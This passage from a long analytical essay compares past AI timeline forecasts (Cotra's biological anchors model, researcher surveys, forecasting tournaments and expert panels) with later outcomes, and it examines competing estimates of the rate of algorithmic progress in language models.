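| Years, correcting only algorithms | 13 | 16 |
| Years, correcting both | 12 | 11 |
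| Algorithms' share of the error, in logarithms | 77% | 53% |

Alexander and Croxton both use 1.3 for the expected rate of algorithmic progress and 3 for the actual rate. They disagree about how fast the forecasters expected compute to grow, with Alexander using 2.8 times a year and Croxton 1.9.

We can check this against the inputs. In Davidson's default settings, the world economy grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of chips used for training grows 55%, which together give a factor of 1.9 a year. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give the same result. Spending doubles every two years, so it multiplies by 1.41 each year, and prices halve every 2.5 years, which contributes a further factor of 1.32.

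But Cotra expected a burst of spending first. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra as expecting a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and Cotra's forecast for 2025 was $1 billion. For spending to rise fiftyfold in five years, it must grow 2.2 times a year. With cheaper chips and better algorithms, effective compute would then grow about 3.8 times a year. So Alexander's figure of 3.6 is about right for Cotra's forecast of 2020 to 2025, and Croxton's 2.5 is about right for what both forecasters expected later. Five years at the faster rate followed by growth at the slower one would close the gap in about 2049, near Cotra's actual median. Growth of 3.6 times a year throughout would have closed it in 2042.

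Alexander's figures are therefore the fairer test of what Cotra expected for the years we can now observe, and Croxton's are better for explaining why the forecast date was so late. But Croxton compares growth measured over a few years with growth expected over several decades, so some of the apparent error will disappear if the present pace doesn't last.

There is a reason to expect that it won't. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training compute has grown 4.8 times a year since 2020 and attributes about a third of that growth to longer training runs, a factor Cotra and Davidson left out. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely, so this source of growth should run out. Using 4.8 as the actual figure lowers algorithms' share of the error to 60% in Alexander's version and 48% in Croxton's.

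So algorithms account for between half and three quarters of the error in growth rates, but only about a fifth of Croxton's revision from 2040 to late 2028. The growth rates explain three to five of those 11 years, depending on which change we make first, and faster algorithmic progress accounts for roughly half of that.

Even the 13-year result depends on removing Cotra's cap on algorithmic progress. If algorithms can supply only three of the 12 orders of magnitude, the other nine must come from compute, which would take 20 years growing at 2.8 times a year. Correcting the rate but not the cap would have shortened the forecast by little more than one year. Alexander's claim that fixing one parameter would have brought the forecast very close is true only if we count the rate and the cap as one parameter.

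Cotra could have avoided part of this error in 2020. With Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted rate of 1.7, the crossing would have taken 18 years, four fewer than with her 1.3. The other five years of the error came from the difference between progress on an old image task and progress at the frontier, which nobody had measured. On a log scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error in the algorithmic rate.

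### The same model with other people's inputs

The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament answered questions close to the inputs of Cotra's model, and Hadshar ran the model with their answers. The resulting median was around 2090.

This was because they were far more cautious about money and chips, not because they expected less from researchers. They expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years after 2024, and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Many of them forecast spending by applying a modest multiplier to the current cost. They thought the compute needed for the ImageNet task would halve every 1.6 years, faster than any rate Cotra used, though the comparison is rough because Cotra was forecasting progress towards something much broader.

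These forecasts failed first. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and Epoch AI estimates that actual costs had passed that by 2023. Computation per dollar had also passed both their forecast for 2024 and Cotra's for 2025, although the superforecasters were asked about retail prices and large companies pay less. Measured against the actual growth that Alexander uses, algorithms account for only about 40% of the superforecasters' error. Most of the error was about how much companies would spend, so their date of 2090 is not a sign that forecasters underrate human ingenuity.

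If anything, Cotra's spending forecast was too high. In 2022 she became less confident that anyone would pay for a billion-dollar training run by 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train.

### What the data can't check

Neither AGI nor transformative AI in Cotra's sense has arrived, so the data have corrected estimates of how fast AI is progressing toward them, but not estimates of how much progress they require.

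There has been one partial test of the forecast's width. Growth of 10.7 times a year since GPT-3 would bring effective compute to around 10²⁹ operations by now. This is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, but AI has not caused a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra gave that anchor only 5% of the weight, so the result hardly affects the forecast. The short-horizon anchor, at 10³², is more interesting to watch because the largest training runs will reach it in about 2029 at the same growth rate.

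The estimates of H, the horizon length, may never be testable. Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that nobody can use the idea in practice to estimate training requirements, because horizons are hard to measure and developers can work around them, for example by training on easier material first. Cotra's H is about how much data each lesson takes in training, while METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do. METR's measurements therefore don't rule out the shortest horizons, although Alexander argues that they do because models already manage tasks that take people hours. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word now complete tasks that take people days. If anything, this suggests that short horizons are enough for more than Cotra expected, although developers have since added training on longer tasks.

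F has a similar problem. Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI algorithms were than the brain partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. An estimate of the state of algorithms in 2020 should depend on what researchers had achieved by then. This one barely did, so it is hard to say whether the starting requirement overstated or understated past research progress.

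### Did the answer come first?

Some critics suspect that Cotra settled on her date because it seemed respectable at the time. If so, had she used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input until the model again gave a date around 2050. The substitution test would then be misleading, since it assumes that the other inputs would have stayed the same.

Cotra's model could give earlier dates with different inputs. Kokotajlo recalls putting his own inputs into her spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than events. Opinion around her was also shifting toward earlier dates. Karnofsky admitted that he gave a lower probability than he would have on another topic.

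Alexander took the suspicion seriously but came to believe it less. Hernandez and Brown's paper provided almost the only measurement available, so there was little room to choose a convenient number, and rounding it up instead of down would still have left the date too late. The pattern of errors is also some evidence against the theory. A forecaster working backwards from 2050 would not have needed to predict a billion-dollar training run by 2025, which was bold in 2020 and made the date earlier. Social pressure may well have influenced the choice to lower the estimate of algorithmic progress, where Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment", but it can't have produced the low measurement she started from.

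### Single values for uncertain inputs

Cotra spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude but gave prices, spending and algorithmic progress a single path each, so the final probabilities left out any doubt about those paths. Alexander recounts that in 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident for this reason. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

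Matthew Barnett had made the same complaint in February of that year, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The price of computation had recently been halving only every three to four years, and Barnett put the chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic at 80%. He suggested similar caution about anything that depends on hardware, possibly including algorithms, and thought the forecast should be wider and later. One reader pointed out in reply that a wider distribution also makes early dates more likely.

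The blogger Nostalgebraist called the model an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. Nostalgebraist mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly, as another input that mattered a lot and that Cotra had spent little time on. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was right about the model's structure but wrong about which input would fail. Of three critics who looked closely at the inputs, one expected the estimate of algorithmic progress to err in the direction it did, one leaned the other way, and one saw that the estimate was shaky but didn't predict the direction of the error.

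A range for algorithmic progress would have helped, but it would still have excluded the threefold annual rate that later estimates support. In Alexander's version of Cotra's calculation, crossing the 12 orders of magnitude takes 22 years. If only the rate of algorithmic progress changes, it takes 27 years with no progress and 17 years at 1.9 times a year, the fastest rate in any of the studies Cotra cited. The range would therefore have run from about 2037 to 2047, while the threefold rate gives 2033.

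## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Cotra and Davidson published models, so we could correct their inputs one at a time. People who answer surveys or enter tournaments usually give only a date or a probability, so we have to work out the cause of an error from other evidence. But these forecasts avoid some of the selection problems described earlier, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and keep every answer. We can also check many of the answers within a year or two.

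### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys go to people who publish at major AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) those of 2,778 in 2023. The organisers ran another survey in 2022. Each time they asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median dates were:

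| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the 2022 survey, and researchers may have decided that they had been underestimating progress. The revision shows only that their opinions changed, and we don't yet know whether the old date or the new one is closer to the truth. Their forecast for when AI could do every occupation moved 26 years later before it moved 48 years earlier, which doesn't fit a steady correction.

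The gap between the two columns is odd. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every job. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the organisers had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the dates should be roughly the same. Perhaps people think of harder cases when they picture a whole job. Changing the wording shifts the date about five times as much as the 13-year revision did, so these medians are weak evidence on whether researchers underrate research.

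Narrower milestones are more useful. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to translate languages as well as people by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Language models were writing competent school essays by 2023, about three years earlier than expected. But respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, and none could. The dates they gave for AI writing a bestselling book (2049) and performing surgery (2053) are still a long way off.

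The 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Agents that can finish a week of software work can presumably do that already. This is early but not surprising, because someone who gives an even chance by 2028 should also give a fair chance by 2026.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2.3% forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom Hadshar counts 80 as superforecasters and 89 as experts. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, so participants had a reason to take each other's views seriously.

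By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four were about AI benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level; QuALITY, questions about long passages of text; and the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
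|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results clearly aren't independent, since a better language model will do better on all of them. If they were, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. At the other extreme, if any AI good enough for the gold medal was certain to reach the other three scores, the chances would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. So the superforecasters almost certainly underestimated progress, and the experts probably did.

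The Olympiad result deserves less weight than the others. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could be resolved by mid-2025 and included in the table only because AI had already won. This is the bias towards early events that Lehmann described. The other three questions had fixed dates. Leaving out the Olympiad raises the averages to 30% for experts and 12.2% for superforecasters, which are still low.

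The tournament also included forecasts about other technologies, which a claim about AI needs for comparison. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

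The participants therefore can't have had a general habit of underestimating technical progress, which is the simplest alternative to the idea that people underrate AI research in particular. But this doesn't quite show that they judged research fairly in other fields, because the climate questions depended heavily on deployment. Somebody has to pay for and build a carbon capture plant, whereas a benchmark record requires only one laboratory to publish one good result. The participants could have underestimated research and overestimated construction in both fields.

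The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They expected more progress in both fields, so specialists may just tend to be optimistic about their own field, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore doesn't mean that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores, especially since MATH had hardly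 any trend to extend.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts for MATH and three other benchmarks. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. Professional forecasters on the site Hypermind competed for prizes by predicting the best score on each benchmark in June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

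*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts of AI performance for June 2022 with the actual results. Forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. AI also did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

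Google published its record MATH result on the forecasts' target date. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Even then, they would have underestimated the pace of progress overall, because they hadn't expected scores above 50% until 2025.

These forecasters were not unusually bad. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected so much by 2025, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what AI could do. Hypermind's software prevented people from entering very wide distributions, but Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety used different software without that limit, and the score AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

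This is probably the clearest recorded case of forecasters giving too little weight to invention. When they made their predictions, the published results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, and without taking the most common of several answers. Google used both techniques on a large model it had trained further on 26 billion tokens (roughly, word fragments) of mathematical text. Forecasters could hardly have predicted that exact combination, but as one reader pointed out, they could have looked at how fast scores rose on earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the original paper. A forecaster who knew that could have assigned a higher probability to a large jump without knowing what would cause it.

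The next year went better for some forecasters. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed MMLU badly again. So not all forecasters underestimated progress, and one big surprise was enough for them to correct much of the underestimate.

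Steinhardt had also listed the improvements he expected, so we can check his reasons as well as his numbers. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, and he guesses that about 8 points came from training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions and much of the rest from a larger model and more data. On MMLU, most of the gain came from scaling up, so anyone who predicted too small a gain that year had mainly underestimated scale.

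The tournament superforecasters who gave the MMLU result a 7.2% chance also badly underestimated spending on training runs, which probably explains some of their error about benchmarks. Some of it also came from not knowing what AI could already do. In their first round of forecasts, made around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, even though AI had just reached 50%. The experts did better, perhaps because they had heard about that result in time.

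### The expert panel and the surprises of 2026

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed an expert panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Most of the questions concern 2030 or 2040, but AI reached several of the forecast levels in 2026.

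In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate the benchmark, meaning a score of at least 90%, by the end of 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, so the median forecast was about four years too late.

The panel also made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician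 at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems, and Armstrong and colleagues had used it as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

An event with a 10% chance is not astonishing by itself, but the experts' reasons are informative. Many who gave low probabilities thought that AI would need "entirely new architectures" or a kind of creativity that language models could not have. Those who gave high probabilities tended to think that steady improvement would be enough, especially with human collaborators and proof-checking software, and this is roughly what happened. The pessimists took future inventions into account but overestimated how many were needed, which is an error about the difficulty of the problem.

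Some of the forecasts were low only because of the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Many respondents thought this delay made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. It requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann proof, so that proof doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

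Another apparent surprise is weak evidence of how far experts underestimated progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best result from any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The experts probably did underestimate progress here, but the test is too small to show that they were wrong by five years.

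The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show more directly why the panel was cautious. In April and May 2026, when the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030.

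The experts expected the long-run trend to continue for eight months and then slow to roughly a fifth of its speed. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, which matches the trend, but growth from 3.4 to 8 hours by the end of 2030 means doubling about every three years. They may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on compute or data. But to extend the trend, they only had to assume that people would keep inventing at the usual rate, without foreseeing any particular invention. METR reported in November that the horizon at 50% success was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a three-hour horizon would reach eight hours in about five months.

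The panel's specialists largely agreed with one another, which is evidence against the idea that people underrated AI research because they were too far away from it. Across 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, the Forecasting Research Institute found statistically significant differences in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists and people in the AI industry gave similar forecasts. The industry group includes 20 people from five leading AI companies, too few to show what those companies' own researchers think.

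Two of the panel's best-known figures are easy to misread. The first report gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the organisers had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030, not how likely it was. They corrected the wording after readers objected. The median AGI date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%), and it would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

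### Forecasts one year ahead

Some people have predicted AI benchmark results quite well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025. About half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the LEAP experts.

| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
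|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

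On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts were too low by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and nearly all of that came from Cybench and OSWorld. Some respondents also had an advantage in forecasting FrontierMath because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%.

Forecasters explained some of their answers by what they thought AI companies would do. Several expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies tune their models for it, and the median forecast was too high. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous, and the median forecast was much too low. In both cases, forecasters misjudged the companies' incentives or gave them too much weight, so these errors are weak evidence of how they rated research.

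The largest underestimate was of revenue, and we can divide it with the logarithms used earlier. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If respondents chose a growth rate and applied it to the figure in front of them, then

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4),

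where 4.75 is how many times revenue actually multiplied and 3.4 is how many times they expected it to. The first factor is 1.36 and the second is 1.40. On a log scale, the outdated starting figure accounts for nearly half of the error. The rest was a real underestimate of how fast customers would start paying for AI.

Cotra came third in this survey. In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she judged her forecasts somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which jumped about a week after she answered. She had predicted revenue of about $17 billion, starting from $4.5 billion. Starting from $6.4 billion, the same growth rate would have given about $24 billion, so again more than half of the error came from the baseline. She noted that people usually expect forecasters to make the opposite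 mistakes, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating AI's usefulness.

Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. She arrived at this mainly by extending the trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and then adding a little in case the recent speed-up was real. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 4 hours 49 minutes for its predecessor. In a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

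The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to locate it. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left too few unsolved tasks to show where its limit was.

As a rough illustration, suppose a model's success rate falls by 15 percentage points each time the tasks double in length. A success rate measured on 19 tasks has a margin of error of about 22 points in each direction, so the horizon estimate could be off by one and a half doublings, or a factor of almost three, either way. METR had also often guessed how long the longest tasks would take a person, because timing people is slow and expensive.

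The interval ranged from barely any improvement over Opus 4.6's predecessor to a nearly fourteenfold increase in the horizon in two and a half months. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and she also relied on examples of agents completing very large, well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser. That was reasonable, but it made her revision partly a judgment about evidence outside METR's measurements.

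METR's later results suggest that her original forecast was better than she feared. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a horizon of around 40 hours, it is at her original 80th percentile, which a well-calibrated forecaster should see exceeded one time in five. It is also well below the 100 hours in her revised forecast, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

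Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index looks better. She predicted that the top score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, and it was 166 in September. At the conversion rate that held when Epoch AI launched the index, this 12-point gain corresponds to 2.4 doublings of the time horizon, from 4.8 hours to about 25. AI therefore improved on a broad mix of benchmarks about as fast as she expected, and the surprise was mostly in long software tasks.

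### Research, spending or a popular target?

The revenue and climate forecasts were wrong mainly about adoption. Revenue depends on how good the models are, but the AI Digest's respondents predicted the benchmarks fairly well and still missed the revenue, so better forecasts of research would probably not have helped them much. The superforecasters' error on MMLU seems to have been largely about scale, and therefore about money. The MATH forecasts for 2022 are the best example of forecasters underestimating new methods.

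FrontierMath is harder to classify. Mathematics suits current training methods because a computer can check the answers, and companies have strong reasons to work on it, since a record score attracts attention. A forecast of a benchmark score is therefore partly a forecast of how many people will try to raise it. In Steinhardt's contest, AI did worse than expected on only one benchmark, which measured robustness to altered images and probably mattered less to companies selling products. If that explains the difference, forecasters may have misjudged where research effort would go more than how much it would achieve.

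Nearly all of the worst underestimates were also about mathematics (MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis). If, for illustration, the errors on these four had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent errors. The four errors are good evidence that many forecasters underestimated AI on problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about the judgment and physical skills that AGI or full automation would also need.

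People closer to the AI companies have made the opposite error, predicting advances too early. In December 2024 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. It didn't, and Musk is very unlikely to have given too little weight to research.

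## Measurements of where gains in AI efficiency come from

The case that Cotra underrated research rests largely on later estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. But researchers infer that rate from models that different companies trained on different data for different purposes, and the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

### Estimating the rate from past models

The simplest method is to choose a level of ability, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fit a trend line to the compute used. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI, does this for models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Across levels of ability, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year. An average using the author's own weights gave a fall of about 60-fold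 a year, or a halving every two months. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Trend lines fitted to only a handful of models are unreliable. Epoch AI notes that they sometimes give ludicrous results, such as gains of 30,000-fold a year. These trend lines also measure how efficiently a company can match an ability that some model already has, which is easier than reaching it first.

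The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. The measure is the loss, which is lower when a model predicts better. In simplified form, they assumed that

loss = A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the number of years since some starting date. The exponents α and β describe how much a larger model or more data helps. Better methods make each parameter worth g times as much every year, and each piece of data h times as much. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so algorithmic progress is g × h a year.

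They tried about 90 versions of this model and chose one that predicted unseen results well. It implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three.

At that pace, algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew about a million-fold. On a log scale, compute accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute. A more careful method, which averages over the order in which the two factors are credited, attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in loss to compute. So compute accounts for most of the gain even in the best-known source for rapid algorithmic progress.

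Ho and colleagues had doubts about the 22,000 figure. No pair of models in their data showed a saving anywhere near that large. They also couldn't tell whether newer models needed less data because of better methods or better data, and they left out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training.

Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, later gave Epoch AI readers a best guess of 10-fold a year including those later improvements, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Published estimates for the main stage run from about 1.1 to 300, including error bars. One reason to believe the rate is several-fold is that gpt-oss-20b, a recent small model, does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exams after training with the same compute, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

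### What can go wrong with the statistics

The model of Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that if this is false, the model can overestimate progress. A company with unusually good methods may beat its rivals with a modest amount of data, and so not collect more. Some models trained on little data will then perform as well as others trained on a lot, and a curve fitted to them will underestimate β, which measures how much data helps. The rate of progress is calculated from how much extra data would have matched a year of better methods. If β is too low, that amount is too large, and progress looks faster than it was.

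In Whitfill's simulations, a moderate bias of this kind made a true rate of 45% a year look like 93%. The bias can also go the other way. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the same 45% looks like 16.5%.

There is some evidence for the first case. Experiments that hold methods fixed gave a β of about 0.37, whereas the fit to past models gave about 0.04. As a rough first estimate, Whitfill suggests that the growth rate could be nine times too high, which would reduce a threefold annual gain to about 13% a year. This correction is probably too large, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the range of model sizes in their data. Ho nevertheless called the criticism potentially "devastating".

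Estimates from inside the companies have a different problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, suggests that his estimate may count some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, and delays in moving data between them might reduce the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though each chip does only as much as before and the growth in compute already includes the new chips.

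### Removing innovations one at a time

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher chooses how much compute to use with each method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations. They changed one component at a time, such as how the network represents word order or the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

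Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for three innovations outside these tests contribute further factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including them brings the total to 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

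The explanation they propose is that the missing gains appear only in larger models. The 7.9 already included the biggest change of the period, from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. So they trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and looked at how loss fell as compute (C) grew. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found that

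- LSTM: remaining loss ∝ C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: remaining loss ∝ C^(−0.093)

Halving the remaining loss takes about 31,000 times more compute with an LSTM but only about 1,700 times more with a Transformer, even though their exponents look similar. Each halving therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 18. In the experiments, this scale-dependent advantage was about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. By contrast, a Transformer without several of the main changes made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's, so those changes help by about the same modest factor at every size.

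The other scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. In an influential 2020 analysis, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, using a model called Chinchilla, showed that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Following the earlier advice wastes more compute as models get larger.

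Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the scale of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two make 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300, and

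log(1,300) / log(3,360) = 3.11 / 3.53 = 88%.

Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times this total. The gap could be due to better data, a long tail of small innovations, or an error in the extrapolation.

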